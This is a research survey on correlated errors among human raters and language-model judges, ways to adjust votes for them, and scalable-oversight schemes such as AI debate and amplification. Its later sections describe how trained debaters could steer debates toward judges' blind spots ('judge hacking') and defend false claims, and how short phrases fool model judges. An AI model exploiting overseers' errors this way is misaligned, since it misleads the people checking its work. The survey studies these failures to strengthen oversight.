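In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess numerical facts and later surprised them by asking them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either one. But the gain was much smaller than from averaging two people's guesses, as Slow Searching's *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014) notes. Vul and Pashler reported that the gain was about a tenth as large when the second guess came immediately and about a third as large when it came three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and again found a benefit from the second guess.

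Koriat's data agree fairly well with this. When people judged the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, their two decisions had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 for the decisions of two different people. By the earlier formula for the variance of an average, asking the same person again would give about 38% of the benefit of asking someone else. This comparison is rough because Koriat's participants chose between two options instead of estimating numbers.

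The 0.02 is probably the correlation between two people after accounting for item difficulty. A mixture of items that most people get right and items that most get wrong would by itself produce a clearly positive correlation, as it did in the 2015 experiments. A second person therefore makes different random errors, which a vote can remove, but tends to get the same difficult items wrong.

Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, conclude that how much a second guess helps depends on how people arrive at it. Rereading a question and repeating the same reasoning may add almost nothing.

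### Evaluators who have seen the AI's answer

People who check an AI system's work often see its answer first, which gives them all the same starting point. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. In the part that tested factual knowledge, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 against 5.6), and those who asked the model nothing further did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy does better than the person or the model alone when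 each knows things the other doesn't, but it does not detect the model's mistakes. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions could also lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in the other part, which tested reading comprehension.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

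The main experiment had 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-way questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language) over several weeks. For each question they

1. stated how likely they thought each answer was;
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate;
3. researched the question online for about twenty minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

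Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer.

Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

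Adding more evaluators might not help much here, because the AI's answer acts like an opinion leader in the jury theorems. If most evaluators accept each answer whether it is right or wrong, a large majority vote scores the same as the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test voting, but in their statistical model, questions varied about three times as much as participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log odds), so people's errors tend to fall on the same questions.

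The results apply to non-experts using simple procedures and a model from 2023. The experiments did not include full debates between AI systems, which might make wrong answers easier to notice.

### People with similar training

Anyone who recruits people to answer subquestions is likely to choose them for similar skills and give them the same instructions. There is little direct evidence on how much this increases their shared mistakes.

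In Knight and Leveson's tables, two programs from the same university failed together on an average of 14.7 inputs per million, and two from different universities on 10.9. These rates are about 40 and 30 times what independence predicts for each group, and the rate was only modestly lower for different universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made, and a participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming had faults that coincided with those of a student with no such experience. But all the participants were studying computing in American universities in the 1980s, so the comparison covers a narrow range of backgrounds.

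Specialised knowledge did not remove the bias towards favourites either. On the blog Data Colada, Simmons describes a football prediction contest with his colleagues at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, all of whom picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. The group was small, and Simmons did not compare it with an equally able group from another field.

A better test would give the same questions, with known answers, to groups of people with similar training and to mixed groups of equal ability, and count how often the members of each group are wrong together. None of the experiments described here did this. The open questions for AI training in the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* include pooling several raters' judgments, weighting them by confidence and letting raters discuss them. Koriat's results suggest that confidence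 weighting and discussion would improve judgments where most raters are right and worsen them where most are wrong. Nobody has measured how often most people would be wrong on the subquestions they would answer in a decomposition tree.

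## Ways to make errors less shared or to correct for them

There are two ways to deal with shared errors. One is to generate the answers differently, so that fewer of them repeat the same mistake. The other is to keep the answers and adjust the vote to account for the overlap in their errors. Researchers have reported gains from both, but the gains often shrink or vanish when the methods are compared with the best single answerer instead of a plain vote.

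### Rescued votes and spoiled votes

Any method that overrides the majority's answer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang call an override a *rescue* if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a *regression* if it does the reverse. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions. The vote in their data was right 78.4% of the time, or 3.6 times as often as it was wrong, so to break even a method had to be 3.6 times as likely to correct a wrong vote as to replace a right one.

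Ma and Zhang used three open reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, on 150 competition mathematics questions. After a vote over 16 responses, they collected eight more answers by having the same model reason again, having it write programs that a computer ran, or having a second model reason about the question. They overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight new answers agreed on a different answer.

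The table covers only the questions where the first vote was wrong, with k = 5. It gives the percentage of cases in which at least five new answers repeated the wrong answer, at least five agreed on another answer, or neither happened.

| Source of the eight new answers | Repeated the wrong answer | Agreed on another answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | 31 | 5 | 65 |
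| Same model, executed programs | 11 | 20 | 70 |
| A more accurate model | 17 | 41 | 42 |
| A less accurate model | 22 | 14 | 65 |

More reasoning by the same model raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points at k = 5, and at k = 7 and above it never changed a vote. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar failure on questions about video clips. A vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4%, against 78.5% for a single call, because the same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots, tended to appear in at least two runs. The best of the three runs scored 80.2%, so the vote's small loss could be chance, but the vote showed no gain.

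### Running a program

Executed programs produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per hundred cases at k = 5, and 2.6 rescues and no regressions at k = 6. Requiring all eight programs to agree cut the gain to 1.7 points, mostly because eight usable outputs were rare. Many programs crashed, ran out of time or only printed a number the model had already worked out, and Ma and Zhang did not count these.

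In an earlier round of the study, gpt-oss-20b either had its programs run or predicted what they would print. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.5), while the predicted outputs changed no votes. The comparison involves overrides on only five distinct questions, but it suggests that the benefit came from the computer's result and not from a new way of thinking about the problem.

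Using a program removes calculation errors, but it cannot correct a misreading of the question. If the model writes the wrong equations, every program that solves them will give the wrong answer, even if it solves them correctly. The coding agents that repeated the missile experiment all ran their code, and 18 of their programs failed on the same inputs because of one mistaken idea about circles.

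### Asking a second model

A more accurate second model gave the largest number of rescues, nine per hundred cases at k = 5, but combining the two models was no more accurate than using the second alone. R1-8B's vote over 16 answers was right on 69.6% of questions, and letting Qwen3-30B override it using eight answers raised this to 83.6%. Qwen3-30B's own vote scored 84.0% over the same eight answers and 84.2% over 16.

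The most promising pair, gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B overriding it, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, but the confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 4.4. When the second model was the weaker one, accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.5 points, depending on k. Ma and Zhang recommend starting with the more accurate model before adding any override.

A second model can also choose among existing answers instead of producing new ones. Letting the larger gpt-oss-120b pick from R1-8B's five most common answers raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 1.1 on another.

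In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this choice separately at each point where the answerers' reasoning diverges. Their program splits each answerer's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree. At each branching point, a judge model reads the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better supported branch. They trained the judge on cases where the popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that popularity would not be a useful cue.

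With models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method scored about 3.2 points above majority voting on average, whereas a model that judged whole solutions did no better than the vote. On grade-school mathematics questions where the majority was wrong but at least one answer was right, this method chose the right answer 65% of the time. Like every method that chooses among existing answers, it can succeed only when at least one of them is right.

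### Changing the question or the evidence

Rewording a question can change a shared error even when the same person or model answers it. The football fans were biased towards the favourite when they placed a bet but not when they estimated the margin of victory. GPT-4o-mini gave one wrong disaster-response plan most of its votes under one prompt and almost none under another.

Different answers aren't always better, though. When Ding randomised the order of options in multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version both scored lower. Reordering exposed the models' bias towards certain positions but did not remove it. On Amazon's product claims, varying the prompt improved the vote less than varying the model did.

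How we count votes across wordings also matters. Suppose a model's success rate on a two-way question is 0.05 under one wording, 0.6 under a second and 0.7 under a third. If we pool the same large number of samples from each, only about 45% are right and the majority vote is wrong. If we instead take a vote within each wording and then a vote over the three results, the right answer wins two to one. But with rates of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, the pooled vote is right and the vote of votes is wrong.

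Giving answerers different evidence addresses the cause that Dietrich and List identified, misleading evidence that all jurors share. If the shared evidence misleads one time in ten, no jury can be right more than 90% of the time. If a very large jury is instead split into three parts, each with its own evidence that misleads one time in ten, the majority of the three verdicts is right 97.2% of the time, provided the three bodies of evidence mislead independently. Independence is hard to achieve in practice, because sources that look different may not be. Three web pages that copy the same mistaken source, for example, are one body of evidence.

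### When two votes should lose to one

Suppose A and B are two versions of one model and always give the same answer, while C is an unrelated model. A and B are each right 70% of the time, and C is right 80% of the time. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, A and B answer yes and C answers no.

The majority vote returns yes. So does a rule that knows the three accuracies but treats the errors as independent, because it multiplies the odds from each vote:

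(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 1.36 to 1 in favour of yes.

But B always repeats A, so B's vote carries no information once we know A's. The correct odds leave out one of the first two factors:

(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58 to 1,

which means that the answer is no with probability 63%. A rule that knows about the copying therefore overrules two votes with one, and it is right to do so.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a more extreme example with three judges. The first and third usually vote alike, and the second usually differs from them. When the second and third vote for label 1 and the first votes for label 0, a rule that assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 97%. The actual probability is 4%, because this split is 25 times as likely when the true label is 0. The example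 is artificial, since two of the judges are wrong more often than right, but it shows that the pattern of agreement can matter more than the accuracy of each judge.

More agreement can make an answer less likely to be correct. Suppose ten judges screen proposals, half of which are good. Each judge independently approves a good proposal with probability 0.8. For a bad proposal, all ten judges approve it one time in ten and all ten reject it otherwise. A proposal with exactly nine approvals must be good, because a bad one gets either ten or none. A proposal with ten approvals has only about a 52% chance of being good, because good proposals get all ten 10.7% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time.

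### Choosing and weighting models

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent and each model were right more than half the time, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. To allow for correlated errors, they start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the model that gives the most information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. They estimate this from labelled questions by counting how often each pattern of answers occurs with each right answer.

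On the medical questions, this method chose two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, while four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI. The selected five had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone, so the gain over a single model was roughly half a percentage point. A variant that only penalised models for repeating the others' answers worked less well, adding GPT-4.1-nano, the second-weakest of the twelve, at the third step.

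Larger panels did worse because their rule has to learn from data what each pattern of votes means. With twelve models there are 4,096 possible patterns, and many rarely occur.

A simpler approach is to give models from the same family less weight. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. Five of the models came from one family, and the errors of all 17 were about as diverse as those of 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5% of questions, depending on the test, the best model was right but a vote weighted by accuracy was wrong.

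Taking a vote within each family and then a vote across families recovered 18 to 26% of these questions. But it counted weak families as much as strong ones, and on one test, VQAv2, it corrected 375 answers while making 404 right answers wrong. Bugaud got steadier results by favouring families with a strong member and dividing each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4. With that division, a model from the family of five keeps about half of its weight. This method beat the accuracy-weighted vote on all three tests, by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

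A trained classifier did better, with gains of 0.6 to 2.5 points. It scores each candidate answer by how many models and model families support it and how accurate those models are. Both methods need labelled questions to measure each model's accuracy, and the classifier also needs them for training.

### Estimating the dependence without an answer key

Subquestions in a decomposition tree have no answer key, so methods that need none are more useful there. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges' scores reflect the true quality of an answer and also other features that several judges respond to, such as length or formal style. Their method has three steps:

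1. Measure how the judges' scores vary together over many items.
2. Separate links between particular pairs of judges from influences that act on many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest of the broad influences as quality, and weight the judges by how closely they follow it.

The method depends on its third step, which is an assumption about the judges. If most judges responded more strongly to length than to quality, the method would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this with a small set of human-rated items.

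On a set of peer reviews, one of the other influences found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, as expected if judges favour long texts. One variant of the method reduced the average scoring error on all six tests with numerical scores. On six tests with two-way labels, the same variant did worse than majority voting on three, while a second variant did better than majority voting on all six.

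They also tested the second variant on wrong answers that contained short phrases known to fool model judges, such as "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted 44 to 67% of these, depending on the phrase, and the new method accepted 0 to 50%. All the answers were wrong, so the test doesn't show how many right answers the method would reject.

Balasubramanian and colleagues model the links between pairs of judges with an Ising model, which has one number for each judge's tendency to vote yes and one for each pair's tendency to vote yes together. They fit the model by guessing the true labels, estimating these numbers from the guesses, using the numbers to improve the guesses, and repeating. If the links between judges are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap between judges. But if the links differ, the best rule also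 depends on which pairs agree, as in the example of the ten judges who screen proposals.

Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, assessed whether texts were relevant to a question, toxic, or accurate summaries. Their votes on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items per task were enough to fit the model. It was right on 91% of relevance questions, against 80% for the plain vote, and on 79% of toxicity questions, against 70%. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus were the most closely linked pair on all three tasks. On the summary task, the judges voted almost independently when the summary was bad, but their votes were strongly linked when it was good.

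### Setting the number of votes required

A committee that approves or rejects items can require more or fewer approvals than a simple majority. Li and Hai calculated how many approvals a committee should require, given how often its members err on good and bad items, how strongly their errors are correlated in each case, and how serious each kind of mistake is. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as checking code, and estimated these quantities from half of the items. They then applied the resulting thresholds to the other half.

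A majority vote had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold to suit the costs, while assuming independent errors, lowered the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlated errors lowered it further to 50.77 (95% confidence interval for the further reduction, 0.68 to 2.33). About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the costs, and one fifth from accounting for the correlations. The thresholds chosen with and without the correlations were the same in 59% of cases.

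The correlations were more useful for predicting a committee's performance. Predictions that assumed independence explained 84% of the variation in loss on new items, and including the correlations raised this to 97%. For repeated samples of one model, no choice of threshold could help much, because the median latent correlation between two samples was 1.00. A majority of three reduced the loss by only 0.001.

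### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule for people that can return a minority's answer even if nobody knows how accurate or how correlated the voters are. It works on a single question and has three steps:

1. Ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer.
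2. Average the predictions.
3. Choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people answer "yes" because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer "no", but they also expect many others to make the mistake. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so "no" is more common than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

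Prelec and colleagues also use invented numbers to show why votes and confidence are not enough. In their model, two thirds of people would answer yes to the Philadelphia question if the truth were no, and 20 in 21 would answer yes if the truth were yes. People know both rates but not which one applies. A yes-voter who reasons correctly predicts that 86% will answer yes, and a no-voter predicts 71%. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% answer yes, so the rule returns no.

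They pair this with a question whose right answer is yes, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In the model, 67% again vote yes, and the voters on each side are just as confident as before. Voters predict only 42% yes votes on average, so the rule returns yes. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence has to give both questions the same answer, so it must get one wrong. Weighting votes by confidence therefore cannot replace the predictions, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

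The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split close to 50–50, which gave the rule little information. A typical art professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, and a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time, because they all knew that expensive works are rare. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

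The proof that the rule works assumes that people draw their answers from one of a few possible worlds, know how common each answer would be in each world, and report honestly. Under these assumptions, the rule gives the best answer given the evidence people have, which may still be wrong. It also needs some people who know better, because the votes on Philadelphia would not be surprising if nobody had heard of Harrisburg.

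The idea has not carried over easily to language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the predictions from how often models' answers agree, instead of asking the models for them. They proved that the right answer's average lead under this rule is no larger than under a majority vote. They suggest that models are accurate enough to leave less shared bias to correct. But their main proof assumes that models err independently once the right answer is fixed, and that no model does worse than random guessing. At least one of these assumptions fails on a question where most models share a mistake, so the proof doesn't settle whether the rule would help there.

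### Why the reported gains differ so much

In Kohli's nine-judge panel, better methods of counting votes recovered little of what was lost to correlated errors, but other researchers report gains of more than 20 points. The table compares several of these results.

| Method | Test | Needs labels | Baseline (%) | Method (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B overrides R1-8B | Competition mathematics | To know which is stronger | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
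| Five models chosen for information | Medicine | Yes | 83.0 | 83.7 | 83.1 |
| Family weights | Images (VQAv2) | Yes | 86.3 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Family weights | Images with text (TextVQA) | Yes | 85.7 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Trained classifier | Images (GQA) | Yes | 63.7 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| CARE, second variant | Summaries | No | 60.0 | 81.4 | — |
| Ising model | Relevance | No | 80.4 | 91.2 | — |
| Ising model | Summaries | No | 56.1 | 80.1 | — |

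The baseline is a majority vote, except in the second row, where it is a panel of the five most accurate models. A dash means the researchers compared their method with other ways of combining votes, not with a single judge.

Gains were largest where the baseline was weakest. The baseline scored 56% on a two-way test with about equal numbers of good and bad summaries, which is barely better than guessing, even though the panel included several strong models. Much of the improvement there did not depend on modelling correlations, since a weighted vote that allowed for judges who lean towards one answer but still assumed independence scored 74%. On relevance, the weighted vote added less than two points to the plain one, and most of the gain came from modelling the links between judges, which added nine.

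Similar results can also look different when papers measure improvement differently. Zhao and colleagues report up to 26.8% less error, but that is compared with majority voting on one test. Averaging the judges' scores would have done nearly as well on that test, and their method had about 9% less error than the average. Kohli measured how much of the large gap to a hypothetical panel of independent judges each method closed. The standard methods closed at most 11% of it on any test. Closing 11% of the 22-point gap on Kohli's hardest test would mean about 9% fewer errors.

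Correlations must also be uneven for a counting rule to exploit them. If judge A copies judge B but not judge C, the rule can give A's vote less weight. If all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated with one another, there is no reason to give any judge more weight, and majority voting is already the best rule for two-way questions of the kind Turkmen and colleagues modelled. A panel of strong models from different companies is closer to this equal case than a panel where one family has five of the 17 votes. That may be why reweighting does little for some panels and a lot for others.

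### Errors that every answerer shares

If every answerer gives the same wrong answer, the votes look the same as if every answerer were right, so a rule that uses only the votes must treat the two cases alike. In Ma and Zhang's data, the right answer was missing from all 16 responses in 12.3% of cases, so no rule for choosing among the responses could have scored above 87.7%. Turkmen and colleagues proved a related limit, an error floor that holds for every rule that uses only the votes.

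Methods that estimate the truth from the votes alone have to treat some shared pattern as the truth. If the strongest pattern is a common mistake, they will give more weight to the judges who make it most consistently. Testing the judges on a few items with known answers can reveal this, provided that whoever supplied the answers did not make the same mistake.

Knowing how often answerers share errors still helps correct one's confidence in a unanimous vote, though it cannot show which unanimous answers are wrong. The predictions that Prelec and colleagues collect add information beyond the votes, but if everyone answers Sydney and expects everyone else to do the same, the predicted and actual shares match, so the rule has no basis for choosing another answer.

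## Oversight protocols when the human answerer is systematically wrong

In several plans for supervising AI systems, people answer the smallest questions in a decomposition tree, and a procedure combines their answers into a judgement on work that nobody could check directly. These plans therefore have to cope with mistakes that no vote can reveal. Early proposals treated mistakes on difficult inputs as a separate problem from occasional lapses. Later ones allow for questions that people get wrong every time, provided there are few of them.

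### Bad copies and bad inputs

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a procedure that splits a task among many copies of a fast, limited agent, so that together they can do more than a single copy could. Small failure rates add up, as they do in any long chain of steps. In an example from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, ten decisions that each go wrong 1% of the time give a bad result 9.6% of the time.

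Christiano called lowering this failure rate *reliability amplification*. In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. At a 1% failure rate, two or more of the copies are bad only 0.03% of the time, but exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the two good copies can't recognise each other's proposals as good, a random pick selects the bad proposal in a third of the cases with one bad copy, and the failure rate stays at about 1%. If they always can, the failure rate falls to 0.03%.

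Lead-by-k voting on puzzle moves relies on right answers being identical, but a decision can have many good answers, so the copies need to be able to recognize them. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies can't tell which answers are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

The scheme also assumes that copies are bad at random, regardless of the question. In Christiano's definition, a copy behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε and is hostile with probability ε. So p(x), the chance of a right answer to question x, is at least 1 − ε for every question, which rules out questions that fool most copies. On such a question, voting would make a wrong answer more likely than asking one copy.

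Christiano treated such inputs as a second problem, *security amplification*. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent fail, and wanted each round of the procedure to multiply that difficulty. He proposed breaking each input into pieces so that no copy of the agent sees all of it. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a different copy handles each word, and other copies work only with a description of how the words fit together, no copy has to read the phrase. This works even if nobody knows in advance that the phrase is dangerous, which is useful because people rarely know their own blind spots.

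For questions that trigger a mistaken intuition, Christiano suggested asking many variants with the details changed and treating the agent's reaction as only one piece of evidence. The agent must already be fairly secure, because the method can't help one that random inputs often defeat. He later added a note that breaking up inputs this way could not work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible.

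### The person as a noisy oracle

Christiano also proposed *AI debate* with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. The debaters repeatedly pick one part of the argument to examine more closely, until they reach a question simple enough for the person to answer. If every question splits into ten and there are six levels of splitting, there are a million questions at the bottom level, and one debate reaches only one of them.

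Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a large computation that one could in principle carry out in full. Debate is then safe if the full computation gives a safe result, and would still do so after small changes to it, and if training the debaters leads to one of these safe results. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, in which case even a perfect shortcut would reach the wrong result.

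Irving's May 2025 UK AISI post on systematic human error models the person as an *oracle* H, a function that the computation can query but not inspect. H gives a probability distribution over answers to each question. To be safe, the computation has to repeat questions often enough to outvote random errors and ask different questions to get around systematic ones.

Few computations stay safe under every possible human mistake. Irving therefore starts with one that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that the human answerer, H, is systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

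Voting removes the random errors, so ε in this assumption has to cover only the traps. In the invented set, one question in five is a trap and a large vote is wrong on exactly those questions, so the assumption holds with ε = 0.2.

### Letting one debater reject answers

The post proposes a debate in which Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may reject the person's answers to any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions, measured by μ. Whenever one of these questions comes up in the debate, he can replace the person's answer with any other.

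If both debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that survives any such set of changes. Suppose μ covers 100 equally likely questions, ε is 0.1, and Alice's statement is true if the right answer to most of them is yes. Bob can change ten answers. If people answer yes to 70 questions, he can lower the count only to 60, so Alice wins. Her statement is true if people are wrong on at most ten questions, because the right answer is then yes to at least 60.

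If people answer yes to 55 questions, Bob can bring the count down to 45 and win, even if all 55 answers were right. The rule therefore makes Alice's victories trustworthy, but she loses on some true statements. Bob doesn't have to be honest or know where people err, because the set of mistakes they actually made is one of the sets that Alice's argument must hold up against.

Bob's set could be far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob's state, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question, and he returns to his saved state after each answer, so he can't adapt to earlier questions. Before the debate, the organisers check on a random sample of questions that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must plan his objections in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving did not know how to let him develop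 them as the debate proceeds. He was also unsure how much of the guarantee would hold for debaters of limited ability.

### The questions that debaters reach

The assumption depends on the distribution μ, which could be the *natural* distribution of questions that people normally receive or the *induced* distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Irving warns that the two could be very different, because debaters may concentrate on strange questions that are rare in ordinary life.

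Training gives debaters a reason to exploit people's mistakes, because a debater defending a false statement can win by steering the debate towards a question where those mistakes support it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this kind of exploitation of human biases *judge hacking*.

Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and half of the questions reached in debate come from that 1%. Someone who tested the judges on a thousand ordinary questions would find about ten mistakes and set ε at 1%. But in the debates, the judges would be wrong half the time, no matter how many of them voted.

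Letting Bob reject some answers doesn't solve this problem, whether his limit is a share of ordinary questions or of the questions that come up in debates. If he may reject 1% of ordinary questions, he can reject every wrong answer. But the questions that decide a particular debate are also a tiny share of ordinary questions, so he can usually reject those too and make Alice lose even when she is right. If he may reject 1% of the questions that come up in debates, he can correct at most one in fifty of the wrong answers. Raising that limit to 50% would let him reject all of them, but it would also let him turn a unanimous vote into a tie.

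Researchers can always observe the induced distribution by running the debaters, so they could test people on a sample of its questions instead of ordinary ones. They would need the right answers to those questions, and they would have to repeat the test as training changed the debaters' behaviour.

### How large should ε be?

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected in the comments on UK AISI's post that experiments can't measure ε on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

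Irving replied that there were roughly two options. Where larger teams with more expertise and time give better answers, researchers could compare those answers with ordinary ones to learn something about ε, although they would also need to know μ. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He described this second option as not amazing.

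Both methods can set ε below the judges' actual error rate. Comparing judges with experts misses the mistakes they share. If ordinary judges are wrong on 3% of questions, and experts are wrong in the same way on a third of those, the measured error rate is 2%. Choosing ε by its effect on the system shows how much error the system can tolerate and still be useful, but the judges may make more errors than that.

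Dai's other objection was that almost no argument might survive the rule. He imagined replacing the person with a *halting oracle*, a device that always answers correctly whether a computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, but ε is a fraction of all possible programs. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle, even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

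Dai asked whether Bob would see the question before choosing his set. In the version with Cliff he does, since the debate starts with the question and the organisers copy Bob afterwards. Irving's reply did not address this objection, which is serious because it applies whenever ε is a fraction of a very large collection of questions and one debate depends on only a few of them.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple to describe people. Tiredness or haste may produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes in a chosen direction. A debater can influence these directed mistakes, so the error rate may depend on how the debate goes as well as on the question.

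### Counting errors within one computation

Later theoretical work measures errors over the questions in a single computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), call a computation *robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives does not change its result. This avoids Dai's problem, because the answers relevant to one program are no longer a tiny share of the total.

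Robustness also lets a person check a single AI system's work without a second system to argue against it. If the AI gives a wrong result, more than a fraction ε of the human answers it reports must be false. The person can therefore answer a random sample of the questions and compare those answers with the reported ones. With ε at 1%, 300 checks would catch at least one false answer more than 95% of the time. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduced the work of such checks by returning the AI to a saved state between questions, much as Irving does with Cliff. In their tests, the checker needed a median of about 76 answers, even for a computation that used 67 million. The answers came from an image classifier, so the tests measure the method's efficiency but not the effect of human mistakes.

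If a computation is robust and people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of its questions, it gives the same result as it would with perfect answerers. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Only rephrasing might change an error that most people share.

Human answers have a different role in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, then either wins by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, or picks one subclaim for further debate. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a statement, which is true if most of them do. If the statement is false, at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so Bob would find a false subclaim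 more than a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she claims that only 50 papers support it, a single error could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so her argument is too sensitive and she loses.

After three levels of such splits, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 190 times raises that chance to 95%, while checking every question at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 answers. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

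The proof defines the right answer to each bottom-level question as the one the person gives. It therefore guarantees that the result agrees with human judgement, even when that judgement is systematically wrong. The ban on sensitive arguments gives some protection, because at a single level people would have to be wrong about 17 of the 99 papers to reverse the result. With three levels, 17³ (4,913) mistakes are enough if they fall in the right places, and that is only 0.5% of the questions. Alice can then defend a false conclusion and never lose, because the person will confirm every answer she gives. Mistakes scattered at random over 5% of the questions would almost never change the result.

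Earlier theoretical work on debate, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also treats the person as an oracle. One recent exception is *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which allows for people who carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on an upper limit on how often this happens in each round. As with Irving's ε, someone has to measure the error rate under the conditions of each application to set that limit.

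It is unclear whether real arguments are stable enough for these methods. AISI's research agenda notes that a proof of stability may be impossible and calls for experiments on how much small changes affect the outcome when people take part.

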